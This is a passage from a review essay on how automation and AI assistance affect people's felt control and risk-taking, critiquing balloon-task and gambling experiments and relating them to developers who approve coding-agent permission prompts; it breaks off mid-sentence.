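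On the assisted trials, the program discarded 32% of key presses at the shortest delay, 44% at the middle one and 50% at the longest. Yet people reported more control with assistance than without it at the two longer delays, and about the same at the shortest. This suggests that felt control didn't depend on the dot doing what people told it to. Only one of the 17 participants noticed that many of their commands had no effect when the dot was moving towards the square.

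Wen, Yamashita and Asama explain this by suggesting that people infer control from success. With a delay of 700 milliseconds, it is hard to match each turn of the dot to the key press that caused it, so people assume they steered well if the dot reached the square quickly. A statistical model supported this explanation, since assistance was related to felt control only through better performance. The researchers acknowledge that the model cannot establish what caused what, because they measured performance and felt control but manipulated neither directly.

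Such help has a limit, which *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* set out to find in two experiments with 30 people each. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. The computer reduced their errors by a fixed share without telling them. If *a* is that share and *e* is the distance by which the person's own movement missed the centre, then

error on the screen = (1 − a) × e

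gap between the person's own movement and what they see = a × e

If someone misses by 100 pixels with 33% automation, the screen shows a miss of 67 pixels, and the cursor is 33 pixels from where the joystick should have put it. With 95% automation, the screen shows a miss of 5 pixels, but the cursor is 95 pixels from where the joystick should have put it. More automation therefore makes people look more skilful but also gives them more evidence that the skill isn't theirs.

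Ratings of control were higher with 33% automation than with none, did not differ significantly from ratings without automation between 66% and 90%, and were lower at 95% and 100%. Ratings of performance kept rising all the way to full automation. People with full automation thought that the tracking was going very well and that they had little to do with it, so poor results cannot be why they felt less in control. The comparator model explains the fall at high levels of automation, but does not by itself explain the rise at 33%, where there was already a mismatch. The cue account explains both if people judge their control by their performance while the mismatch is small and hard to detect, and by the mismatch once it becomes obvious.

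No such percentage applies to an approver, because a developer doesn't write a slightly wrong command for the agent to partly correct. An agent that writes and runs whole commands seems closer to the upper end of the scale, where felt control was lower, but the 90% turning point comes from one joystick task, and the researchers doubt it would be the same elsewhere.

Another fair objection is that hidden help is not delegation, since people who do not know about the machine cannot feel that they have handed anything over. But knowing about the help may matter less than this objection implies. The joystick paper cites an experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura in which assistance raised felt control even after the researchers had told participants about it.

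Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, went further and told participants that their action would often do nothing. Twenty-four participants pressed a key to brake a moving circle and stop it near a target, but on 90 of every 105 trials the system stopped the circle regardless of what they did. After each trial, participants rated from 0 to 10 to what extent they had stopped the circle themselves.

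The average rating was about 6.8 when the key worked the brake, and still 5.8 when it had no effect on the circle's stopping. People could not be sure which kind of trial they were on, and a circle that stopped near the target shortly after they pressed the key looked like one they had stopped.

Nakashima and Kumada made the circle flash white at the moment of the key press on half of the automatic trials in one block. The flash did not help to stop the circle, but ratings rose from 5.82 to 6.08. When the flash came at random moments instead, ratings fell from 5.91 to 5.54, so the increase depended on the circle responding to the key press. There was no such increase in a second experiment, where the key press made a square appear next to the circle.

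These changes are small on an eleven-point scale, but they fit the cue account. If a permission prompt visibly responds to a click, in the same panel where the command then runs, the approver might feel more strongly that they caused the result than if the prompt just disappears.

### Machines that are right more or less often

Coding agents usually do what people want. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) varied how well the computer did its job, which the autopilot experiment did not do. They recruited 40 people and analysed the results of 34.

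On each of 432 trials, a participant briefly saw a cloud of dots moving left or right among other dots that moved at random, and had to avoid the cloud by pressing the correct arrow key. On half of the trials they chose the key themselves, and on the other half they had to press a key the computer had already chosen. A sound followed, and they estimated whether it had come 250, 750 or 1,250 milliseconds after the press. They found out whether the answer was correct only after giving this estimate.

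The computer came in three versions. One was right less often than the participants, one about as often, and one more often. On half the trials, the computer also showed its confidence in each direction as a number up to 100.

Binding was strongest with the least reliable version of the computer. People underestimated the interval by 159 milliseconds with that version, 146 with the middle one and 127 with the most reliable one. Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted this order, reasoning that people who cannot rely on a machine put more mental effort into controlling the task themselves, and that this effort strengthens their sense of agency.

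But reliability made a significant difference only when the computer displayed its confidence. On those trials, people underestimated the interval by 184 milliseconds with the least reliable version and by 121 with the most reliable one. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that people used the display to judge how hard the trial was and how much help to expect, so they could adjust their effort before responding. Without it, they had to work this out from the feedback, which came after they had pressed the key.

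Two features of the design could also explain this pattern. When participants chose the key themselves and the display was off, the computer contributed nothing to the trial, so there was no reason for its reliability to affect them. The computer's confidence also depended on its reliability, so participants may have been responding to the numbers on the screen rather than to any knowledge of how often the computer had been wrong.

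More seriously, one result contradicts the autopilot experiment. On trials without the display, binding was stronger when the computer chose the key than when the participant did (156 milliseconds against 121). If binding measures felt control, participants felt more in control when they had to follow the computer's choice. With the display on, it made no difference to binding who chose.

Vantrepotte and colleagues did not ask people how much control they felt, because the answers might have influenced later ratings of how acceptable the system was, so there is nothing to check the time estimates against. They also treat binding as a sign of how much effort people think the task needs. If so, the experiment may show only that people work harder with a less reliable machine, which is less surprising. People did not prefer the less reliable machine, and average ratings of usefulness rose from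 45 for the least reliable version to 67 for the most reliable one.

These results offer only tentative guidance for permission prompts. A prompt that displays only the command resembles the trials without confidence figures, in which a change in reliability did not affect binding. If an agent marked some of its proposals as doubtful, approvers might put more effort into those and feel more involved in the outcome. An earlier experiment, *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions*, also found that people had a stronger sense of agency when a system gave them information about its decisions. But assistance from the system strengthened their sense of agency too, so the experiment does not support the idea that help from a machine always weakens it.

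### Misses and false alarms

The dot task had only one kind of error, but many automated systems can either miss a hazard or give a false alarm. Two systems with the same overall reliability can therefore affect people very differently, and the comparator model gives some reason to expect misses and false alarms to have opposite effects on felt control.

Suppose a program screens an agent's commands and warns the approver about any that look dangerous. Out of 1,000 commands, 10 are dangerous. The invented figures below compare the program's lenient and strict settings.

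| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands it warns about | 6 | 9 |
| Misses | 4 | 1 |
| False alarms | 20 | 100 |
| Commands it classifies correctly | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Chance of danger when it gives no warning | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Chance of danger when it gives a warning | 23% | 8% |

Under the lenient setting, an approver who has learned these rates is almost certain that a command without a warning is safe. If that command then deletes a folder, the comparator model predicts a weaker sense of agency, because the result contradicts what the approver confidently expected. The goal-based account predicts the same, because nobody wanted the folder deleted.

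If the approver makes the final decision, each false alarm may instead make them feel slightly more in control, although it wastes their time. Most warnings are false under both settings, so the approver already suspects that the command is harmless. They read it, decide that it is fine and allow it, and nothing bad happens. They predicted the result correctly, wanted it, and got it by choosing to overrule the machine.

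If this is right, the strict setting could make people feel more in control even though it is wrong about four times as often. Its extra errors are nearly all false alarms, and it has fewer misses. This is an inference from the model, not an experimental result.

The argument depends heavily on whether the driver or the car acts on the alarm. In their review of driving automation, Wen and colleagues suggest that drivers keep a sense of agency as long as the car's movement matches their intention, even if it does not match the exact movement they predicted. If a car brakes by itself because it misidentifies a shadow as a pedestrian, the braking goes against the driver's intention to keep going, so this kind of false alarm should lower felt control just as a miss does.

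People can also obey a false alarm. An approver who rejects a harmless command because of a warning usually won't learn that it was harmless. They see no damage, as they predicted, and may credit themselves with preventing it, so the mistaken rejection would increase their felt control.

| Error | What the person expects or intends | What happens | Likely effect on felt control |
|---|---|---|---|
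| Miss | No harm | Harm | Falls |
| False alarm that the person overrules | No harm | No harm | Holds steady or rises |
| False alarm that the person obeys | Refusing prevents harm | No harm | Holds steady or rises |
| False alarm that the machine acts on | To carry on | An interruption | Falls |

Permission prompts work much like a strict alarm. An agent that asks before every shell command stops for hundreds of harmless ones, and the approver can overrule each of these false alarms with a click. By the argument above, this should keep felt control high if the approver reads each command and has a reason to expect it to be safe. Someone who clicks without reading has made no specific prediction that the result could confirm, and is closer to the participants who pressed the space bar and said afterwards that they had not caused the ghost to move.

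## Experiments on felt control and risk-taking without automation

If clicking "approve" makes a developer feel less in control, that may not change how much risk they take. Experiments with gambling games can test whether felt control affects risk-taking without involving people's beliefs about machines, because no machine makes the decisions. In most of these experiments, people took more risk when they had more control, whereas the worry about approvers is that they take more risk when they feel less in control. But the experimenters usually changed something simpler than felt control, such as a half-second delay or who picked the gamble, and it is often unclear whether felt control changed too.

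### How the balloon task works

*The moderating role of legal emotions* describes a version of the balloon task in which a participant sees a deflated balloon and two counters, one for the money earned on that balloon and one for the money already banked. Pressing one key inflates the balloon a little and adds a small sum to the first counter. Pressing another key banks that money and brings up the next balloon. If the balloon bursts before the participant banks the money, they lose only what was on the first counter.

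The program draws each balloon's bursting point at random between 1 and 128 pumps. If the balloon has survived so far, the chance that it bursts on pump *i* is, as *Relationship of the balloon analog risk task to neurocognitive impairment* gives it,

x = 1 / (128 − i + 1)

This is 0.8% on the first pump, 1.5% on the 64th and 100% on the 128th. Every pump earns the same amount but puts more money at stake. If a pump earns one cent, someone who plans to stop after *k* pumps can expect to bank *k* × (128 − *k*) / 128 cents:

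| Planned pumps | Chance that the balloon survives | Average earnings per balloon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 9 cents |
| 30 | 77% | 23 cents |
| 64 | 50% | 32 cents |
| 100 | 22% | 22 cents |

The usual score is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst. Researchers leave out burst balloons because they can't know when the person would have stopped. This makes the score too low, since a balloon is more likely to survive when the person stops early.

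A high score can mean that someone likes risk, but it can also mean that they think the balloons are strong, and some people may just like pressing the key. The participants in *The moderating role of legal emotions* knew that a balloon could burst anywhere between 1 and 128 pumps. Those in the other study knew only that each balloon would eventually burst and that the bursting point varied, so they had to guess the odds.

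### Risk or the urge to act

Ashby describes two sets of experiments that varied people's control in this task by making the balloon grow either as soon as they pressed the key or about half a second later. People took more risk when it grew immediately. The delay did not affect the odds or the payoffs, so Ashby counts these results as direct support for the prediction that a greater sense of agency increases risk-taking.

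*Control Alters Risk-Taking* (Karsh, Haklay and colleagues, 2021) reports one of these sets of experiments and reaches a different conclusion. In the first two experiments, each key press raised the risk of losing real money, as usual, and people pumped more when the balloon responded immediately than when it responded after 450 milliseconds. In the third, the researchers reversed the task, so that each press let air out and made a loss less likely. People still pressed more often with immediate feedback, and so took less risk. If immediate feedback made people bolder, they should have pressed less often.

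Karsh and colleagues conclude that an effective action makes people want to act, whether or not acting is risky. The effect did not depend on whether people knew about the delay or on the strategy they had deliberately chosen. If they are right, some of the pumping that the balloon task counts as an appetite for risk comes from wanting to pump.

The delay had a modest effect. According to the supplement to *Control Alters Risk-Taking*, people of average impulsivity in the first experiment pumped about 1.8 more times per balloon when the response was immediate than when it was delayed. Highly impulsive people pumped about 2.5 more times, and the least impulsive showed no reliable difference. The main effect of the delay appeared again in the second and third experiments, but the pattern with impulsivity did not.

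Güney, Kapadia and colleagues give another reason not to equate pressing with risk-taking. They had 272 people play a similar game, the Angling Risk Task, in versions where the risk rose, stayed constant or fell as the game went on. People took more actions when the risk was falling. A researcher who only counted actions would mistake this sensible behaviour for a greater willingness to take risks.

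### When doing nothing is the risky option

Whether acting is risky for an approver depends on how the agent works. If the agent waits for permission before each command, leaving the prompt unanswered is safe, and a strong urge to act could lead the approver to click "approve". (Refusing usually takes a click too, so the urge to act does not favour approval over refusal.) If the agent carries on unless someone presses a stop button, doing nothing is the risky option. If Karsh and colleagues are right, people would be more likely to press a stop button that works instantly, and the same increase in felt control would make them safer.

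*Attention costs drive differences between active and passive risk-taking* (König-Kersting, Lohse and Merkel, 2026) compared risks that people take by acting with risks they take by doing nothing. In one round, participants began with a lottery that paid €6 whatever happened. Each adjustment took €0.60 from one of two equally likely outcomes and added €0.90 to the other, so after ten adjustments the lottery paid either nothing or €15. Some participants had to click to make each adjustment, while for others the adjustments happened automatically until they clicked to stop them. Other groups began with the riskiest lottery and moved towards the safe one.

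In a laboratory experiment with 199 participants and five seconds between adjustments, how much risk people took did not depend significantly on whether they had to click to change the risk or click to keep it the same. The researchers had expected a difference because earlier surveys suggested that people see a risk as smaller when they take it by doing nothing. They then ran the task online over ten days with 212 participants, who had to remember to log in to act. This time, people took more risk when doing nothing increased it, and less when doing nothing reduced it.

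König-Kersting and colleagues attribute the difference to the burden of paying attention. A developer who starts an agent and turns to other work is in much the same position as the online participants. They may be exposed to more danger than they would have chosen, even though their appetite for risk hasn't changed and perhaps their felt control hasn't either. Requiring an answer before each action avoids this if people read what they are answering.

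### Choosing a gamble and taking part in it

Letting people choose is another common way to give them control. A 2026 preprint describes three experiments, with 74, 66 and 55 participants, in which people bet on cues that they had either selected or been assigned. They wagered more on the ones they had selected. With the first trial of choice left out, the averages were:

| Experiment | Selected cue | Assigned cue |
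|---|---|---|
| First | 24.5 bills | 21.4 bills |
| Second | 31.3 bills | 27.8 bills |
| Third | 21.1 bills | 18.3 bills |

The difference is small but consistent, at about three bills each time, or between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation. Wagers also rose as people repeated the task, with no consistent sign that they rose faster when people could choose. Repetition can also raise risk-taking with physical danger. In *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation*, Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot (2025) had people walk on a virtual plank suspended in mid-air. With each opportunity, participants' emotional responses faded and they took more risk. An approver could become bolder over hundreds of prompts in the same way, however much control they felt at the start.

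Choosing may have raised wagers for reasons other than felt control. People tend to choose what they already favour, as Klusowski and colleagues found with prizes hidden in boxes, and may bet more on it for that reason. The comparison condition can also do more than remove agency. In one condition of *Choosing increases the value of non-instrumental information*, people chose a gamble and then had the choice vetoed, and the researchers acknowledge that the veto might have made people dissatisfied at losing control. Approvers are in a different position because they never picked a command for the agent to overrule.

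Martinez, Bonnefon and Hoskens (2009), in *Active Involvement, not Illusory Control, increases Risk Taking in a Gambling Game*, separated choosing a gamble from physically taking part in it. They gave 100 psychology students 60 chips each and showed them three urns of 24 balls each. The first urn had twelve winning balls and paid 2 to 1, the second had eight and paid 3 to 1, and the third had six and paid 4 to 1, so a bet on any urn had an expected value of zero. On each of six turns, the student bet some chips on an urn, and someone drew a ball.

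Half of the students chose the urn, and the dealer chose it for the other half. The dealer secretly copied the choices of the previous student who had been free to choose, so both groups faced the same odds. Separately, half of the students drew the ball themselves and half watched the dealer draw it. Before playing, each student said how many chips they expected to finish with. Martinez and colleagues used this number as their main measure of the illusion of control.

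Students who chose the urn expected to finish with more chips but did not bet more, whereas those who drew the ball bet more without expecting to finish with more. These expectations fit the students' beliefs about their chances, since 58 of the 100 thought that choosing the urn improved one's chances and only 14 thought that drawing the ball did.

Choosing made the students more optimistic, but the experiment found no increase in their risk-taking. This is evidence against the theory that control raises risk-taking by making danger look smaller. Still, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Martinez and colleagues calculated that with 100 people they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect equivalent to a difference of about half a standard deviation between two equal groups. The effect of choice in the three wagering experiments was less than half that size, and those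 experiments used a more sensitive method, comparing each person with themselves.

The result for drawing the ball fits earlier work that Martinez and colleagues review. Casino patrons bet more on their own rolls of the dice than on other people's. In a card game by Fernandez-Duque and Wifall, nine cards out of ten won a dollar and the tenth lost everything. Some people drew the cards themselves, and others watched someone else draw and decided when to stop. The watchers stopped sooner. An approver is more like a watcher, because they decide whether the next step goes ahead but the agent takes it. These results therefore suggest that approvers would be more cautious than people who act themselves.

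Martinez and colleagues think that drawing the ball is exciting and that excited people take more risks. They cite a finding that aroused people will pay more for lotteries and less for insurance. But they did not measure excitement, and their results do not rule out felt control as the cause. Expecting to win is only one part of feeling in control. A person can feel strongly that they drew a losing ball without ever having thought that their hand was luckier than the dealer's. Taking part may also produce an illusion of control only once play has begun, as one of their reviewers suggested, and the students answered the question before then.

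If excitement is the explanation, the effect may hardly apply to permission prompts. Few people find the fortieth prompt of the day thrilling.

### Predictability as the real cause

Delaying the outcome of an action, such as a balloon growing half a second late, may make people feel less in control, but it may also make them less sure what will happen next. In *Sense of Agency and Risk-Taking*, Imaizumi (2026) tried to separate these two effects in laboratory experiments. Delaying the outcome made people more uncertain and less willing to take risks, but did not change their sense of agency. Changing how predictable the outcome was affected their sense of agency, how predictable the outcome seemed, and how much risk they took. Imaizumi suggests that perceived predictability may matter more for risk-taking than the sense of agency does.

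This is only a short conference abstract without sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is weak evidence. But it casts doubt on an assumption behind the balloon experiments, that delay changes the sense of agency. Ashby calls delay a highly effective way to manipulate the sense of agency and cites earlier research that validated it. If a delay can reduce risk-taking while felt control stays the same, experiments that changed only the delay are not good evidence about felt control.

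In *Does a Strong Sense of Agency Make You Take More Risks?*, Yalciner and Beck came closer to the right test by changing felt control first and then measuring risk-taking. Fifty students pressed one of two keys to make a blue or yellow balloon appear. For half of them, each key always produced the same colour, and for the others the colour was random. Students who could determine the colour reported more control. They also underestimated the interval between the key press and the balloon by 23 milliseconds on average, while the other group overestimated it by 35, so the binding measure agreed with the ratings.

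Everyone then did the balloon task with blue, yellow and grey balloons, of which only the grey were new. The students who had controlled the colours pumped the blue and yellow balloons more than the grey ones. The other group pumped all three colours alike. Because both groups had seen blue and yellow balloons before, familiarity alone cannot explain the difference.

The results do not fully support the poster's conclusion that a stronger sense of agency increases risk-taking. Among the students who had controlled the colours, the difference between the blue and grey balloons was not significant on its own. The effect also did not extend to the grey balloon, although it should have if feeling in control had made these students bolder in general. And the manipulation changed predictability, because only one group could tell which balloon was coming. Imaizumi's explanation therefore fits this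 experiment as well as Yalciner and Beck's does.

Across both groups, the students averaged between 22 and 25 pumps, depending on the colour. If their balloons could survive up to 128 pumps, as in the standard task, they stopped much too early, and taking more risk improved their expected results. In that case, the experiment cannot show that felt control would lead people to take risks that aren't worth taking, which may include approving an unread command to save a minute.

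### Helplessness and gambling

Kent (2024), in *The Power of Personal Control in Financial Decisions Under Risk*, argues the opposite, that losing control makes people take more risk. Both Kent and Ashby connect a loss of control with less dopamine activity. Ashby infers that rewards become less attractive, so people gamble less. Kent instead infers that people try to make up for the lost dopamine activity, and that uncertain rewards are a good way to do this because they provoke more of it than certain ones.

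Kent tested this in an online experiment with 273 people. They first decided how much of $10 to invest in a gamble with an even chance of losing the investment. Then they had 15 seconds for each of ten anagrams, which were easy for the control group and extremely hard for the two other groups. One of these two groups read a description of the task that did not mention cognitive ability, in case wounded pride was the real cause of any effect. The control group solved 8.2 anagrams on average and the others about 1.3. Everyone then decided how much of another $10 to invest in a gamble with a two-thirds chance of loss.

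Average investments barely differed. The control group invested $6.02, and the two groups with hard anagrams invested $6.38 and $5.83. But in a regression comparing how each group's investments changed over time, investments in the hard-anagram groups rose by $1.22 and $1.02 relative to the control group. Kent concludes that helplessness causes people to take more risk.

That regression's coefficients imply that investments fell in every group, by about $1.50 in the control group and by $0.28 and $0.48 in the others. So the people who had struggled with the anagrams cut back less than the control group, but they did not take more risk than before. The coefficients also imply that these two groups were investing about $2 less than the control group before anyone had seen an anagram, although random assignment should have made the groups similar. Groups that start unusually low often move back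 towards the average without any intervention, which could account for part or all of the effect.

It is also uncertain whether the anagrams worked by lowering felt control. Failing at nine out of ten puzzles is also frustrating, and the manipulation check asked people how well they had performed, not how much control they felt.

Kent's other evidence comes from real gambling. During 2021, the Australian state of New South Wales locked down some areas and not others. Afterwards, estimated betting on gaming machines was 4.8% higher than before in areas without a lockdown, 8% higher in areas with one, and almost 10% higher where the restrictions had been strictest. Kent also analysed household survey answers from 3,776 people. Those whose sense of control over their lives had dropped substantially in four years spent about $27 more a month on gambling than others.

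A lockdown takes away much more than felt control. Kent notes that overall household spending had returned to normal before the betting figures begin, which makes a general spending spree unlikely, but people may still have missed gambling in particular. The survey recorded gambling in the same year as its second measurement of control, so gambling could have lowered felt control rather than the reverse. People who lose money gambling may well come to feel that they have little control over their lives.

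These findings may not conflict with the gambling experiments. Kent's participants lost control in one part of life and then took risks in another, where they could decide freely how much to bet. In the urn and balloon games, people's control over the gamble itself varied. Approving a command resembles these games, because the approver lacks control over the action that carries the risk. But a developer who has spent months feeling sidelined by an agent might be closer to Kent's survey respondents.

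### Which direction the evidence favours

The experiments suggest that people take less risk when they have less control over a gamble. People took less risk in the balloon task when their actions took effect after a delay, bet less when a dealer drew the ball, and wagered less on cues they had not picked. These results don't support the claim that approvers take more risks because they feel less in control. Kent's results are the main evidence for that claim, but they include only one experiment, which is hard to trust.

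The evidence that felt control itself causes the difference is much weaker. Delay may work by changing the urge to press a key, as Karsh and colleagues found, or by making people uncertain, as Imaizumi suggests. Choice may work by letting people bet on what they already like. Yalciner and Beck raised felt control, but they also made outcomes more predictable. A better experiment would also keep outcomes equally predictable for everyone and require one click for either option.

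The distinction between control and predictability is important for approvers because an AI agent can leave them with little sense of control while its actions remain predictable. In these games, people who had less control usually also knew less about what would happen. A developer whose agent has completed 500 commands without trouble may feel that they contribute almost nothing, yet be confident about what the next command will do. That developer should be cautious if felt control drives risk-taking, but bold if predictability does. If it is predictability, they will be most confident just before the agent makes one of its rare mistakes.

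## Experiments that measure risk-taking with automation or an AI partner

In gambling games without machines, people mostly took less risk when they had less control. Chen and Zhang's *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* suggests that the same happens when a computer takes over part of the game. With more automation, people felt less in control and took less risk, contrary to the claim about approvers. Two of the paper's three experiments measured both felt control and risk-taking, which makes it the most direct test of the first two links in that claim. Experiments with AI partners, chatbots and robots have had more varied results, largely because the machines in them did very different things.

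### A balloon that inflates itself

In the first experiment, 55 undergraduates played two versions of the balloon task for real money. In the manual version, they pressed a key for every pump. In the automated version, they pressed the key once, and the computer added a pump every 0.3 seconds until they pressed the space bar. Every pump earned ¥0.01, and each balloon burst at a random point between the 2nd and 45th pumps.

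On balloons that did not burst, people averaged 16.97 pumps by hand and 14.81 when the computer did the pumping, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Someone who knew the bursting range would have earned most by stopping at 22 or 23 pumps, so automation moved people further from the best choice. (Chen and Zhang also report fewer bursts with automation, but they give standard deviations of 83 and 74 for the number of burst balloons, which is impossible when nobody inflated more than 60.)

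Participants' sense of control may not explain this result. Chen and Zhang did not measure it in the first experiment, and automation also changed the pace of the game. They matched the computer's speed to the average pause between pumps in a pilot experiment, but people who pump by hand can slow down to think as the balloon gets bigger. The computer kept pumping, so people may have stopped early because they were afraid of pressing the space bar too late.

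In the automated version, the balloon also keeps inflating until it bursts unless the person stops it, whereas in the manual version it stays intact if they do nothing. This could increase risk-taking if people forgot about the balloon, but they are unlikely to forget when each one lasts only a few seconds.

The urge to act, which Karsh and colleagues found behind some of the pumping in the ordinary balloon task, is a more plausible influence. This urge adds pumps when people inflate the balloon manually, but once an automated balloon is growing, the only useful action is stopping it, so the same urge would lead to fewer pumps even if people's appetite for risk had not changed.

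The automated version is also more like an agent that works until someone stops it than like one that waits for permission.

### Who starts the balloon

The second experiment avoided most of these problems. Every balloon inflated automatically, at one pump every 0.1 seconds, and participants pressed the space bar to stop it. The four levels of automation differed only in how the inflation started. Forty-three people played 30 balloons at each level. After each balloon, they rated on a seven-point scale how much in control of the inflation they had felt.

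| Automation | Who chose the key | Who chose the moment | Who started the balloon | Felt control | Pumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Person | Person | Person | 5.12 | Not reported |
| Low | Computer | Person | Person | 4.58 | 21.71 |
| Medium | Computer | Computer | Person | 4.10 | 21.19 |
| High | No key needed | Computer | Computer | 3.77 | 20.49 |

Felt control fell with each step, which supports the first link in the claim. The medium level is the most like a permission prompt, because the computer decided what the person should press and when. (The likeness is limited, since the balloon started anyway if the person did not press the key within two seconds.)

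The evidence on risk-taking is less clear. People felt most in control without automation, so if felt control increases risk-taking, they should have pumped most at that level. But Chen and Zhang give no average for that level and found no significant difference between it and any other. The pattern they describe is based on the other three levels.

The differences between those three levels were also very small. At ten pumps a second, the gap between low and high automation amounts to pressing the space bar about 0.12 seconds earlier. Distorted time perception could produce a gap of that size. In the tone experiment by Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, people who chose when to press judged the interval 113 milliseconds shorter, on average, than people who only watched. Those intervals were about as long as these balloons took to inflate.

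If participants judged when to stop partly by how long the balloon had been inflating, they would let it grow for longer when they felt that less time had passed. Starting the balloon themselves could therefore have led to more pumps without making them any bolder. This explanation is speculative, since they could also see the balloon's size. An experiment with a slower balloon could test it, because an error of a tenth of a second would then hardly change the number of pumps.

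### What the mediation analysis can show

Chen and Zhang used a mediation analysis to test whether felt control explained the effect of automation. They estimated an indirect effect of −0.44 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.36), meaning that each step up in automation went with 0.44 fewer pumps through lower felt control. The remaining direct effect was not significant, so they concluded that felt control completely mediated the effect.

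In the notation introduced earlier, *a* is the effect of automation on felt control and *b* is the effect of felt control on risk-taking. Ratings fell by about 0.45 points per step, so the indirect effect implies that each additional point of felt control went with roughly one more pump:

a × b = −0.45 × 0.97 ≈ −0.44

The claim about approvers needs *b* to be negative, and here it is positive.

*b* is a doubtful measure of the effect of felt control, because participants gave their ratings after seeing how the balloon turned out. The analysis used only balloons that did not burst, so every rating in it followed a win, and more pumps meant a bigger win. Wen, Yamashita and Asama found signs that people infer control from success. If Chen and Zhang's participants did the same, they felt more in control because they pumped more, not the other way around.

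The analysis also pooled all participants' balloons and treated each balloon as a separate case, which can create an apparent mediation where there is none. Suppose one person always pumps 25 times, and their ratings of control fall from 6 to 4.5 over the four levels of automation. Another always pumps 17 times, and their ratings fall from 4 to 2.5. Automation has no effect on how much either of them pumps. At every level, the person whose ratings are two points higher pumps eight more times, so the pooled data give a *b* of 4. Ratings fall by 0.5 per level (*a* = −0.5), so the indirect effect is −2 pumps per level, which a direct effect of +2 cancels. This would make felt control seem to affect pumping, although the result comes only from one person being both more confident and bolder than the other.

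Pooling also makes the confidence interval too narrow, because it treats thousands of balloons from 43 people as if each came from a different person.

Chen and Zhang also compared each person with themselves, which makes the result less vulnerable to differences between people. People averaged 22.50 pumps on balloons where they reported more control and 19.84 where they reported less. So felt control and pumping probably rose and fell together within the same person, but this comparison still cannot show which came first. To find out, experimenters would have to manipulate felt control, or at least ask about it while the balloon was still growing.

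### Warnings that make pumping safer

In the third experiment, 51 people started each balloon with a key press, and the computer then inflated it at ten pumps a second. For some balloons, the word "warning" flashed in red for a tenth of a second. Before each balloon, participants learned whether the chance of a warning was 80%, 50% or 20%. Chen and Zhang treat these percentages as levels of reliability because they count a balloon without a warning as a miss.

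| Chance of a warning | Pumps | Felt control |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 37.41 | 3.91 |
| 50% | 34.61 | 3.72 |
| 20% | 32.45 | 3.46 |

People pumped more and felt more in control when warnings were more likely. (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian found that binding, by contrast, was strongest with their least reliable computer.) The indirect effect through felt control was 0.55 pumps per level (confidence interval 0.42 to 0.70), and the direct effect was 2.14 (1.73 to 2.56). Even if one accepts the mediation analysis, felt control accounts for only about a fifth of the total effect.

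The rest could easily come from what the warnings told people about the balloon. Each balloon burst at a random point between the 20th and the 80th pump. Without a warning, someone who plans to stop after *k* pumps, where *k* is at least 20, can expect to earn

k × (80 − k) / 61

times the value of one pump. This is highest at 40 pumps, where it comes to about 26.

A warning changes the calculation. It appeared when the balloon had reached between 45% and 55% of its bursting point. If *w* is the pump at which it appeared and *B* is the bursting point, then

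w / 0.55 ≤ B ≤ w / 0.45

After a warning at pump 30, *B* must lie between 54.5 and 66.7, so the first 54 pumps are safe and the balloon will burst between the 55th and the 66th.

| Warning appears at pump | Balloon bursts between pumps | Safe number of pumps |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 28 and 33 | 27 |
| 30 | 55 and 66 | 54 |
| 40 | 73 and 80 | 72 |

A player who knew this rule would never burst a balloon with a warning and would earn an average of about 45 pumps' worth of money from each one. On balloons without warnings, the most they could average by always stopping at the same point is about 26 pumps' worth. It is unclear how much of the rule the participants worked out, but they had three practice balloons with warnings and then 90 more balloons to learn it from.

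The absence of a warning is also informative. Suppose a balloon has reached 30 pumps with no warning. If warnings appear on 80% of balloons, one that was about to burst would probably have triggered a warning already, and the chance that it bursts in the next ten pumps is about 8%. If warnings appear on 20% of balloons, the chance is about 18%. A person with the same appetite for risk should therefore pump further when warnings are more common.

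The number of bursts supports this explanation. Chen and Zhang found no significant difference in bursts even though people pumped more, which suggests better judgement rather than greater risk-taking. If people had stopped five pumps later without knowing any more about the balloons, two or three more of every 30 would have burst, and an experiment of this size should probably have detected that increase.

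The same reasoning applies to a developer with a good security scanner. If the scanner flags nearly every dangerous command, the developer can reasonably approve more of the unflagged commands without reading them, because the chance of harm is lower. Someone who counted only unread approvals would think the scanner had made the developer reckless.

### An AI partner in place of a person

In the first experiment of *Human-AI cooperation makes individuals more risk seeking* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 100 students played the balloon task alone, with a human partner and with an AI partner. They took the most risk alone, less with the AI and the least with the human, so the title is true only in comparison with a human partner. Chen and Zhang also found that people were more cautious when a computer did the pumping than when they played alone.

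A second group of 151 students each played with only one kind of partner, and those with an AI partner again took more risk than those with a human.

In the next experiment, with 199 students, Geng and colleagues also measured how responsible people felt for the task. The students with an AI partner took more risk even though they felt more responsible, contrary to the theory of diffusion of responsibility. They report standardised coefficients (which put all the variables on a common scale) of 0.69 for the effect of having an AI partner on responsibility and 0.23 for the effect of responsibility on pumping. The indirect effect through responsibility is therefore about 0.16, or 38% of the total effect of 0.42.

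This analysis has the same weakness as Chen and Zhang's, since the experimenters assigned the partner but only measured responsibility. Concern for the partner is another possible explanation. In the experiment by Wallach, Kogan and Bem, men became more cautious when each chose alone for a group of three. Students may likewise have been reluctant to gamble on behalf of another student, while they had less reason to worry about disappointing a computer.

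In their last experiment, Geng and colleagues told people they had succeeded or failed and then had them play again. After success, those with an AI partner took more responsibility for the result than those with a human partner. After failure, the difference was not significant. The indirect effect on risk-taking was 0.08 after success and 0.01 after failure, and only the first was significantly different from zero.

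This suggests that developers whose agent usually succeeds may come to see its successes as their own and take more risks because they feel more responsible, not less. But these students played a game together with a partner, and it is uncertain whether people who only approve a partner's proposals would claim as much credit.

### Advice from a chatbot

A machine that gives advice leaves the person to carry out the action. Bagnari de Seabra (2024), in *AI and Decision-Making Under Risk*, a master's dissertation, tested the effect of such advice with a version of the Bomb Risk Elicitation Task. Participants saw 64 face-down cards and chose how many to turn over. Each card earned €0.20, but one hidden card wiped out everything. Someone who turned over *k* cards could expect to earn

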